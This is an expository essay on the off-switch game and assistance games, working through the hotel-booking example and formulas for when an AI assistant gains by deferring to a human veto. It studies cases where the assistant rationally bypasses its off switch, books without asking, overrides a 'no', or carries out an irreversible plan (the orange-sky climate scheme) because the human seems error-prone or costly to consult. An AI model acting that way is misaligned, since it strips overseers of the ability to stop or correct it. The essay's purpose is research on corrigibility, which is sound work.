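# How far results on AI deference depend on an available human

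## What do the deference results say, and where does the human enter them?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an artificial assistant working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The two share one payoff, which measures how well things turn out for the person, and the assistant has to work out from her words and behaviour what counts as a good outcome. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study the risks that arise because designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal may do harm, and may also have reason to keep anyone from stopping it.

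The best-known results about these games concern deference. They show that, under certain conditions, an assistant that is unsure what a person wants serves her better by letting her approve or veto its plan than by acting alone. The conditions include that she always answers, that her answer is right and immediate, and that answering doesn't burden her. How much of the result holds for people who don't meet these conditions depends on exactly which assumptions about her the proofs use.

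### Utility, belief and the hotel

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated deference in 2019 with an example about a hotel, and Neth (2025) added a second version in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Alice has an AI assistant, Rob, which can either book an expensive hotel for her or do nothing. The booking's utility, U, measures how good it would be for Alice. Doing nothing has utility 0, so a booking with U = 20 leaves her better off and one with U = -20 leaves her worse off. Alice knows U. Before Alice says anything, Rob has only a prior belief about U, which assigns a probability to each value it might take.

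In Russell's version (case A), Rob's belief about the value of booking is uniform between -40 and 60, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. The expected utility of booking is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 10. Rob maximises expected utility, so left to itself it books, because 10 is higher than the 0 for not booking. There is still a 40% chance that Alice would have been happier without the hotel. In Neth's version (case B), Rob is more confident. Its belief is uniform between -10 and 90, so booking has an expected utility of 40 and only a 10% chance of being bad.

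### The assistance game

The standard definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), and for some years the games went by that paper's title, or CIRL for short. One of the paper's examples of a badly chosen goal is a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, avoids hand-written goals by inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. But a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the goal it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there, which is a poor way to teach it.

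The game has two players, the person and the assistant. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state after any pair of actions. It also has a reward function with a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences, a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The person sees θ at the start, but the assistant knows only the prior. At every timestep, both players observe the current state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. There is always an optimal pair in which the players' choices depend on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. This makes the game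 far easier to solve than cooperative games in general, and it is why an analysis of deference needs to track little more than the assistant's belief.

Both players collect the same reward, so the person gains by teaching and the assistant by learning, with no separate bonus for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the assistant watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. On her own she would make two paperclips. If she does so here, an assistant that assumes she is an expert acting alone learns only that she prefers paperclips, guesses that the preference is sizeable, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own two items, but the assistant concludes that she is close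 to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The model therefore assumes a person who takes part in every round and chooses her actions according to what the assistant needs to learn.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this two-player game as the base case of a wider class called assistance games, and that name has stuck. The person is just as present in recent work. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues for the framework because it scores the assistant on what the user really wants, whereas the usual training on human feedback rewards whatever the user approves. Scoring the assistant on what the user wants removes a motive to deceive and adds a motive to interact with the user. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated play in which the person observes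 a hidden state of the world. The assistant observes only the person's actions, so it would have nothing to learn from if the person did nothing.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing wondered whether people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant would not disable its off switch, using the smallest version of the assistance game in which the question arises.

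The assistant has a single action in mind, such as booking the hotel, and it moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer: it proposes the action, waits, and lets the person allow or stop it. The payoffs, which are the same for both players, are these:

| Assistant's move | Person stops the action | Person allows the action |
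|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait (defer) | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Only in the top row does the person's choice make any difference. Write π(U) for the chance that she allows the action when its utility is U. For a given U, deferring then yields U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, which comes to π(U)U on average. The assistant does not know U, so it averages again over its belief and arrives at E[π(U)U], where E stands for the expected value. Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the best the assistant can do without the person is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

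Δ = E[π(U)U] - max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the assistant does best to defer. If it is negative, the assistant does better to ignore the person and either act or switch off, whichever looks better from where it stands. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity can also take this form:

Δ = min( E[-U(1 - π(U))], E[π(U)U] )

The expression on the left is the gain from deferring rather than acting at once. Bad actions that the person stops increase this gain, and good actions that she stops reduce it. The expression on the right is the gain from deferring rather than switching off, which increases with the good actions she allows and decreases with the bad ones she allows.

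### Theorem 1

Now suppose the person is rational in the simple sense that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so π(U) is 1 when U ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, so deferring is never worse than the best unaided choice. They also proved that if the assistant gives nonzero probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive, so deferring is the single best move.

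In the expression on the left, 1 - π(U) is now 1 when U is negative and 0 otherwise. Only bad actions contribute, so the expression equals the probability of a bad action times its average harm, Pr(U < 0) × E[-U | U < 0]. Only good actions contribute to the expression on the right, which equals Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Neither product can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, cannot be negative either. If U has a nonzero probability of being positive and of being negative, both products are above zero, and so is Δ.

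The hotel example illustrates this with numbers. In case A, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, midway between 0 and 60. With probability 0.4 she says no and the payoff is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, against 10 for booking at once, so Δ is 8. This equals the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents, since a bad booking has probability 0.4 and does 20 of harm on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

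In case B, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, against 40 for booking at once, so Δ is 0.5. Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel and still does better to let her decide. The theorem is attractive as a safety result because an assistant, however confident, has some reason to defer as long as it has not ruled out being wrong. If Rob's belief ran from 0 to 100 instead, with no chance of a bad booking, deferring and booking would both be worth 50 and Rob would have no reason to prefer either.

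### The size of the incentive

If the person is ideal, the sign of Δ determines whether deferring is worthwhile. For anyone else, the size of Δ matters more. An actual person may stop good actions or let bad ones through, and getting her answer may take time and effort. The actual incentive to defer is the ideal Δ minus the expected utility lost in these ways. Deferring therefore remains worthwhile in case A if the total expected loss is less than 8, but in case B only if it is less than 0.5, which is little more than 1% of the booking's initial value.

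The two cases differ in how confident the assistant is that the action is good. The range of possible utilities is 100 wide in both, but in case B little of it lies below zero, so a veto would prevent little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same effect for a normal (bell-shaped) belief. For a fixed mean, Δ grows with the standard deviation and shrinks to zero as the standard deviation does. With a mean of 10 and an ideal person, Δ is about 4 when the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 when it is 10, and about 0.04 when it is 5. The same pattern holds for an assistant that expects the action to be bad. It would switch itself off if left alone, and the person is useful to it because she may allow an action it would have dropped.

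Δ depends on what the assistant believes about U, whether or not those beliefs are justified. An assistant that is confident for bad reasons therefore has as small a Δ as one that is equally confident for good reasons, even though a veto would do the most good when the assistant is badly calibrated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the assistant gets a noisy reading of what an unknown customer wants. Making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants widens the margin Δ, but it lowers the value the assistant delivers, which peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence. That value falls more sharply when the assistant has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the person's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U. An assistant with another source might disable its off switch, learn about U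 from that source, and then decide for itself.

### Answers that carry no information, and assistants that need none

Theorem 1 assumes that the assistant is unsure and that the person's answer tracks U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what happens when either assumption fails.

Suppose the person answers at random, allowing the action with a fixed probability p whatever U is. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so never exceeds the value of the best unaided choice, which is the larger of the two. Deferring ties with that choice only when she always gives the answer the assistant would have chosen anyway or when E[U] is 0. If Alice decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 5 in case A, where booking at once is worth 10, and 20 in case B, where booking at once is worth 40. The assistant has no more reason to respect an off switch controlled by such a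 person than one that lightning might trip.

This also explains why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only when somebody's answer can reduce it. In the standard models of planning, an agent that is unsure of its reward function and can never learn more about it behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. Without Alice, Rob is such an agent, so it treats the hotel as worth 10 and books it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) completely solves the problem of how well a noisy human's answer has to track U, for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error.

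Corollary 1 in the off-switch paper covers the case where the person's answers do track U but the assistant already knows U. If U is positive, the assistant's expected loss from deferring is U × (1 - π(U)), the value of the action times the chance that she wrongly stops it. If U is negative, the expected loss is the size of the harm times the chance that she wrongly allows it. Neither loss can be below zero, so deferring is optimal only if the person is rational, and even then it only ties with the assistant's own best choice. If Rob knows that the hotel is worth 30 to Alice and expects her to approve nine times in ten, deferring is worth 27, so Rob does better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an assistant that knows what the person wants and can do whatever she can do gains nothing from her veto and may lose by it. They attribute the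 incentive to defer to uncertainty about her preferences, combined with the assumption that she is good at choosing what she prefers.

### Free information, and the difference between asking and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published its best-known proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) draws attention to another forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

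Good's theorem concerns an agent that has to pick one of several acts and may first make a free observation, whose result will be exactly one of e₁, e₂ and so on. If the agent chooses now, it gets the expected utility of the act f that looks best now. If it observes first, it gets the best act for each result, weighted by how likely the result is. According to the theorem, observing first is never worse in expectation:

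Σ Pr(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

where each maximum runs over the available acts. To see why, take the act that looks best now. Whatever the observation shows, that act is still available afterwards, and the agent will drop it only for something better in the light of the result. So for each result the informed choice is at least as good as the original one, and the average over results must be too. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains, the gain is strict whenever there is some probability that the result will change the decision.

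Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. The acts available after the observation must be equivalent to those available before, and observing must not alter the facts that matter. He illustrates how this can fail with a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, read "free" strictly, as excluding costs of time and opportunity as well as money. They also dispute the theorem itself, using cases in which an observer cannot tell exactly what evidence a glance has provided. That difficulty does not arise when the observer clearly hears a yes or no.

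Some of these conditions apply to the assistant and would matter even if Alice were perfect. Neth argues that real assistants may fail them. An agent can sometimes be right, by its own standards, to refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, has imprecise probabilities, or is not quite certain that it will update correctly. That uncertainty is hard to rule out for any machine, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

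Even when Good's theorem fully applies, it covers asking, whereas the off-switch game is about deferring. Asking here means getting the person's answer as information while keeping the choice, and deferring means letting her answer decide what happens. Neth points out that deferring changes the options as well as the beliefs. Once Rob has deferred, it can no longer book the hotel if Alice says no.

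If Alice is ideal, asking her and deferring to her lead to the same action. When Rob asks and she says no, it learns that U is below zero and drops the booking of its own accord. When she says yes, it books. Asking and deferring are therefore both worth 18 in case A. If Alice answers by tossing a coin, as before, deferring is worth only 5. Asking is worth 10, because Rob learns nothing from her answer, ignores it and books. In general, asking is worth at least as much as deferring, since an assistant that asks can always choose to do what the person said. By Good's theorem, asking is also worth at least as much as acting alone. Deferring can be worth less than acting alone, as it is when Alice tosses a coin.

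So the theorem gives a well-behaved assistant a standing reason to listen, but not to obey. Obedience matters more for the off switch, because an assistant that merely asks may hear "stop", judge that the person is mistaken, and carry on. Neth calls the result cold comfort, which seems fair.

### Where the proof relies on the person

Theorem 1 assumes that the person responds, that her response is correct, and that it comes in time and with no loss of utility. We call this the availability premise. The rules of the general assistance game include a version of it, since the person acts at every timestep and the assistant always sees what she does. In the off-switch game, each part of the premise enters the argument at a different point.

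The assumption that Alice responds enters with the payoff table, before any proof begins. The table has a column for stopping the action and a column for allowing it, but none for silence. The first expression for Δ relies on the same assumption. In it, Alice allows the action with probability π(U) and stops it with probability 1 - π(U), which leaves no probability for a message she never sees. The original description does not settle what her silence would mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the assistant wait for her response, which suggests that nothing happens without one. But they define π(U) as the probability that she does not press the off switch, and by that definition the action goes ahead if she is asleep. The two readings give the same result if Alice always answers.

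The proof uses the assumption that Alice responds correctly at the step where it replaces π(U) with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. Everything before that step holds for any person, including the one with the coin. The step removes the good actions from one expression and the bad actions from the other, and without it either expression could be negative. For the assumption to hold, Alice has to know U, and so has to know whatever facts about the hotel bear on it. She also has to answer according to U, and Rob has to receive the answer she meant to give. A person who reasons perfectly but sees only part of the situation can fail this condition, as can a careless person. Rob also has to believe that Alice meets the condition, because Δ is calculated from Rob's own estimate of π. If Rob thinks she is unreliable, she will not be allowed to decide, even if she never errs.

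The table assumes that Alice responds promptly and without being burdened. An action she allows is worth U, the same as if Rob had acted without waiting, and an action she stops is worth 0, the same as if Rob had switched itself off unprompted. The first equality would fail if the room were gone by the time Alice looked at her phone, and both would fail if she minded the interruption. If each proposal makes Alice worse off by a fixed amount, the proof is unchanged until the last line, where that amount is subtracted from Δ. A loss of 1 would leave Rob with an incentive to defer of 7 in case A and -0.5 in case B. In case B, Rob would therefore book without asking Alice, even though she was ready to give the right answer.

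## What changes when the human sometimes answers wrongly?

Suppose Alice always answers Rob promptly but gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. This is the simplest way to add mistakes to the off-switch game, and it is enough to reverse the result in case B.

### A fixed error rate

Neth works through case B, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. If she would like it, she approves with probability 1 - ε and gains 45 on average. If she wouldn't, she approves by mistake with probability ε and loses 5 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

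0.9 × (1 - ε) × 45 - 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 - 41ε

Booking at once is still worth 40, so deferring is the worse choice when Alice's error rate, ε, exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. This means deferring is worse even if she answers correctly 98% of the time.

Neth doesn't apply the error rate to case A, but the same calculation gives 18 - 26ε for deferring, compared with 10 for booking at once. Rob therefore does better by deferring as long as the error rate is below 8/26, or about 31%, which is 25 times the limit in case B.

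Both limits come from the ratio L/(G + L), where G is the probability of a good booking times its average benefit, and L is the probability of a bad booking times its average harm. Booking at once is worth G - L, and deferring is worth G - ε(G + L), so for an action that looks good on balance, deferring is better only if ε is below L/(G + L). This limit is always below 50%, and it falls towards zero as the assistant becomes surer that the action is good. Neth can therefore construct a case like B for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

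Nearly all the damage in case B comes from wrong vetoes. Of the 41 in the formula, 40.5 comes from good bookings that Alice turns down by mistake and only 0.5 from bad ones she lets through.

Lapses of judgement are only one source of wrong answers. Rob may mishear Alice over a bad line, which engineers could perhaps fix. But Alice may also lie about what she wants, deceive herself about it, or answer strategically. Designers might try to build Rob to ignore these possibilities, but Neth doubts that this would work, because an assistant needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and developers are unlikely to deploy one that lacks it.

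### Asking a fallible person

With an error rate of 2%, deferring in case B is worth 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Rob could instead ask Alice but keep the final choice. If she says no, the probability of a mistaken no was 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and that of a correct one was 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, so Rob's confidence that she would like the hotel drops from 90% to about 16%. But on average, she gains nine times as much utility from a booking she likes as she loses from one she dislikes. Booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8 after her no, so Rob books.

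Rob books whatever Alice says, so asking is worth exactly 40, as Neth points out. As information, her free answer neither helps nor harms. A binding answer lowers the expected utility by 0.32, because in 11.6% of cases it makes Rob drop a booking that still looks worthwhile. Alice may object to being overruled when she says no, since Rob books the hotel even though he thinks it 84% likely that she is right.

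### Errors that are rarer when more is at stake

People are more likely to choose wrongly between two options that are almost equally good than between a good one and a terrible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues capture this with a noisy human who allows an action of utility U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(-U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone Alice is. As β approaches zero, she becomes the ideal person of Theorem 1, and as it grows, her answers become closer to coin tosses. If β is 10, she misjudges a booking worth 5 or -5 about 38% of the time, one worth 20 or -20 about 12% of the time, and one worth 50 or -50 less than 1% of the time.

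Errors of this kind do much less damage. In case B, Rob does better by deferring to such a person as long as β is below about 6.6. At that level, Alice gives the wrong answer in nearly 8% of cases overall, more than six times the limit for a fixed error rate. Rob can tolerate this because most of her wrong vetoes now block bookings that were worth little.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula, their Theorem 2, for an assistant whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

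Δ = σ²E[π′] - |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the person corrects the assistant, by stopping an action it would have taken or allowing one it would have dropped. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose if these corrections had nothing to do with U, as they would if lightning tripped the switch. In the other term, π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat its average, E[π′], as a loose measure of the person's rationality. The formula multiplies this average by σ² because a person who can tell good actions from bad is more useful to an assistant that is less sure whether its action is good.

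The proof starts from the value of deferring, E[π(U)U]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which for a normal belief is σ²E[π′]. Deferring is therefore worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′], and subtracting the value of the best unaided choice, the larger of μ and 0, gives the theorem. The proof doesn't rely on the logistic curve, so the formula holds for any smooth pattern of answers. If the person is on average no likelier to approve a better action than a worse one, σ²E[π′] is zero or negative and the assistant gains nothing by deferring.

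For the logistic model there is a simpler test. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, which is mainly about groups of assistants, prove that a single assistant with a normal belief does best to defer exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

At equality, deferring is only as good as the best unaided choice. For a positive μ, the proof starts from the gain from deferring rather than acting, which is the average of -U/(1 + exp(U/β)). This is the product of an exponential factor, exp(-U/2β), and an odd function, one whose values at U and -U cancel. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential factor rescales it and lowers its centre by σ²/2β, but leaves its width unchanged. The average of an odd function over a bell curve centred on zero is zero, and the new curve is centred on zero when μ = σ²/2β. The case of a negative μ follows by symmetry.

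If σ and β are both 1, for example, the limit is 0.5. An assistant that expects an action to be worth 0.48 defers, since waiting is worth 0.49, but one that expects 0.55 acts at once.

The test also shows how quickly the room for human error shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. The table covers three normally distributed beliefs about the hotel, all with a mean of 10.

| Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Largest β at which deferring pays | How often an Alice with this β misjudges a booking worth 10 |
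|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 38% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.03% |

Each time Rob's uncertainty halves, the largest β it can accept falls to a quarter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the far end of this range with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they write, for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is drive safely to the school, so σ is small. The toddler couldn't tell whether something was wrong with the driving, so β is large. Δ is then negative, and driving on has positive expected utility, so the car drives on. Their argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning, and they note that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The logistic curve also fits a toddler poorly, since small children don't judge better when more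 is at stake.

### Wrong vetoes and wrong approvals

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* does without both the normal belief and the logistic curve. Five numbers turn out to be enough for any belief and any pattern of error. They are the probability p⁺ that the action is good, the average utility of the good actions (e⁺) and of the bad ones (e⁻), and the probability that the person answers correctly when the action is good (r⁺) and when it is bad (r⁻). With p⁻ = 1 - p⁺, deferring is worth

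p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 - r⁻)e⁻

The theorem's statement mistakenly has r⁻ in place of 1 - r⁻, but the proof has the right term. Acting at once is better than deferring when the value lost through wrong vetoes, p⁺(1 - r⁺)e⁺, is greater than the harm avoided through correct ones, p⁻r⁻|e⁻|. With the same error rate on both sides, this condition gives Neth's 1.2% for case B.

Alice's total number of mistakes may be a poor guide to whether Rob should defer to her, because the two kinds of error have different effects. Suppose that in case B she never turns down a good booking but lets half of the bad ones through. She is wrong 5% of the time, and deferring to her is worth 40.25, so Rob defers. Now suppose that she catches every bad booking but turns down 2% of the good ones. She is wrong only 1.8% of the time, but deferring is worth 39.69, so Rob books without her. When an assistant is already fairly confident,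 a wrongly rejected booking reduces the value of deferring much more than a wrongly approved one.

Standard game theory deals with rational players, so the paper replaces such a person with a player who is always rational but whose goal is random. This player maximises U with some probability and otherwise maximises -U, which means that she tries to do as badly as possible. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this assumption counterintuitive and also object that the assistant in this version never learns anything about what the person wants.

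Their first objection matters little when the person has only two options, because the wrong answer is then also the worst answer, and the payoffs don't depend on why she gave it. With three or more options, the two can differ. For example, someone who misses the best hotel on a list will pick the second best more often than the worst.

The second objection is more serious, and Benavoli and colleagues base their own model on it. In their main version, the person first sends the assistant noisy comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The assistant estimates her tastes from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The theoretical results agree with the earlier ones, including Corollary 1 on assistants that have no uncertainty left.

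In 1,000 simulations, assistants learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of those tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty by different approximate methods sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another. So an assistant may fail to defer because of how it stores what it has learned, even if it has good reason to be unsure.

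### Learning from orders that may be wrong

In the off-switch game, the assistant hears only one answer. Over many rounds, it could catch some of the person's mistakes by comparing each new instruction with earlier ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. They suggest that a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

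Milli and colleagues compare two kinds of robot. One is blindly obedient and follows every order. The other treats orders as evidence about what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best. In each round of the simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its value is a weighted sum of them, with weights that only the person knows. She chooses which action to order according to a many-option version of the logistic model, with β = 2, so she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one. Milli and colleagues measure how often the second robot obeys and how much more value it produces than the blindly obedient one, which they call the autonomy advantage.

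If the robot has the right model of the person and updates correctly, the expected autonomy advantage is never negative. This fits the earlier point that asking is worth at least as much as deferring. Milli and colleagues also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the person is rational. With anyone else, the robot obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are optimal. The worse the person's choices are, the larger the advantage the robot can eventually gain, but the robot takes longer to gain it because the person's orders are also poorer evidence of what they want.

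All this assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues studied what happens when it is wrong, starting with a robot that has the wrong value of β. The optimal robot can then go wrong, because β determines how much it relies on orders compared with its prior belief. A simpler robot ignores the prior and adopts whatever preferences make the orders so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). A wrong β scales all of this robot's estimated preference weights by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions and its behaviour stay the same. The simpler robot is also at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences.

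Missing features are more dangerous than superfluous ones. Suppose Rob judges hotels by price alone, and Alice orders the mid-priced one because it is by the sea. Whether Rob thinks she likes high prices or low ones, he never ranks the mid-priced hotel first, so he can only conclude that she has made a mistake. In the simulations, robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than if they had followed every order.

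A robot can test whether its model is missing features. It obeys unconditionally for the first ten rounds and checks whether its model, given each order alone, would have picked the ordered action. A sound model would nearly always do so. If the model often picks a different action, the robot assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying. This test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

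### Mistakes that repeat themselves

The person in these simulations makes random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many orders, while systematic mistakes do not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone whose bias repeatedly keeps her from choosing an option she prefers. An observer who expects only random noise may conclude that she doesn't want it.

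In Case B with a 2% error rate, the chance that Alice would like the hotel is 16% after she says no once. If her mistakes are independent, a second no reduces it to 0.4%, and Rob gives up on the booking. But suppose Alice's mistaken noes all come from a lasting tendency to recoil from large bills, even for trips she would be glad she took. She would then say no however often Rob asked, so a second no adds no information and should leave the chance at 16%. If Rob counts it as fresh evidence, Rob becomes far too certain that she wouldn't like the hotel.

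Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such misreadings. Because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences, they simulated people with known preferences and a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. An assistant that treated a biased person's errors as random sometimes did worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Asking can therefore do harm when the assistant misunderstands the person. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes correct updating.

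When the assistant knew the bias, most of the biases, at least at some strengths, made the person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals her preference. Even an assistant that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed random noise.

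However, it is hard to find out which bias a person has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out that any behaviour can result from a preference or a bias. A dislike of the hotel would explain Alice's repeated refusals just as well as a horror of bills would. The paper's experiments tested learning the biases from data, with some of the true preferences supplied to make the task easier. This helped somewhat, but the benefit was much smaller than the loss from modelling the person's planning with a neural network instead of an exact, slightly wrong model.

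An assistant will therefore usually have a somewhat inaccurate model of the person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, even a small inaccuracy can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. For problems with continuous actions and any set of observed choices, the paper constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true preferences are far from the inferred ones. The construction is contrived, since it distorts her behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant happened to observe.

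Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so a better model gives a better guarantee. The condition roughly rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when their liking for chocolate grows. A simple navigation problem they found violates the condition. But in their experiments, which used simulated biases and real human play, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred preferences.

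The difference between random and systematic error also matters for language models, which developers train partly on people's ratings of answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), neural networks tolerate a lot of random mislabelling but are likely to learn errors that are all in the same direction, as they may be when raters work under the same conditions. More data doesn't reliably fix this, but a better model of the raters can help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes training on questions that each had three biased answers and one unbiased one. Systems that used the same β (how rational the rater is assumed to be) for every question were right about 2% of the time on one dataset and 9 to 10% on another. Varying β from question to question raised this to 68% and 49%, respectively.

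### When the assistant's own belief is wrong

One can reply that an assistant is right to ignore a poor judge, just as a car should not obey a toddler. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong too, and that operators should not accept their refusals in those cases. Neth agrees that Rob acts rationally when it books without asking an unreliable Alice, and that this looks acceptable from the outside if Rob's prior is reasonable.

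The assistant's prior may not be reasonable. The off-switch game was appealing partly because the assistant would defer to a person even if designers specified her goals incorrectly. But if she can make mistakes, whether it defers depends on its prior, and Neth expects a good prior to be as hard to specify as a good goal.

Suppose that the evidence in the hotel example supports the belief in case A, but a design fault gives Rob the more confident belief in case B. If Alice never errs, Rob defers under either belief and the fault does her no harm. If she errs 5% of the time, the fault leads Rob to book at once. Booking is worth 10 under the belief that the evidence supports, whereas deferring would have been worth 16.7.

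The effects of a bad hotel booking are short-lived, but Neth borrows a more serious case from Russell, in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident in the plan but isn't certain that people would report their preferences correctly, so he goes ahead without asking. Neth considers the suggestion that such failures would be very rare, and replies that a single one could be irreversible and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures will be rare.

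Neth sees a dilemma for attempts to prove that AI systems will be beneficial. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, but real systems may not meet those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems, but little follows from them. Neth leaves open whether any assumptions in between are realistic and still strong enough to support interesting guarantees.

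The condition |μ| ≤ σ²/2β goes some way towards such a middle position, because it allows for human error and limits how much is acceptable for a given belief. But μ, σ and β are all the assistant's own estimates. If it underestimates σ or overestimates β, it may wrongly conclude that it should act alone instead of waiting for an answer.

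## What changes when an answer is costly or slow?

Suppose now that Alice never makes a mistake, but answering Rob has a drawback for her, such as breaking her concentration. If each answer reduces Δ by a fixed amount c, Rob has a reason to defer only while c is below 8 in case A and 0.5 in case B. Above that limit, Rob books on its own.

### A price on every answer

The same limits apply to asking, since asking and deferring lead to the same action when the person is ideal. Good's theorem does not apply here because it covers only free information.

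Errors and costs use up the same margin. If Alice answers wrongly 1% of the time in case B, her mistakes use up 0.41 of the 0.5 margin, and Rob defers only if an answer costs her less than 0.09. In case A, a 10% error rate uses up 2.6 and leaves 5.4 for the cost of an answer.

Learning also shrinks the margin Δ, which disappears along with the assistant's uncertainty. Any fixed cost, however small, will eventually exceed it, so an assistant that keeps learning about Alice will at some point stop consulting her. This is good if what it has learned is true. But suppose again that a design fault gives Rob the belief in case B while the evidence supports the one in case A. With a cost of 1, Rob books at once. Judged by the evidence, booking is worth 10, while deferring would have been worth 17.

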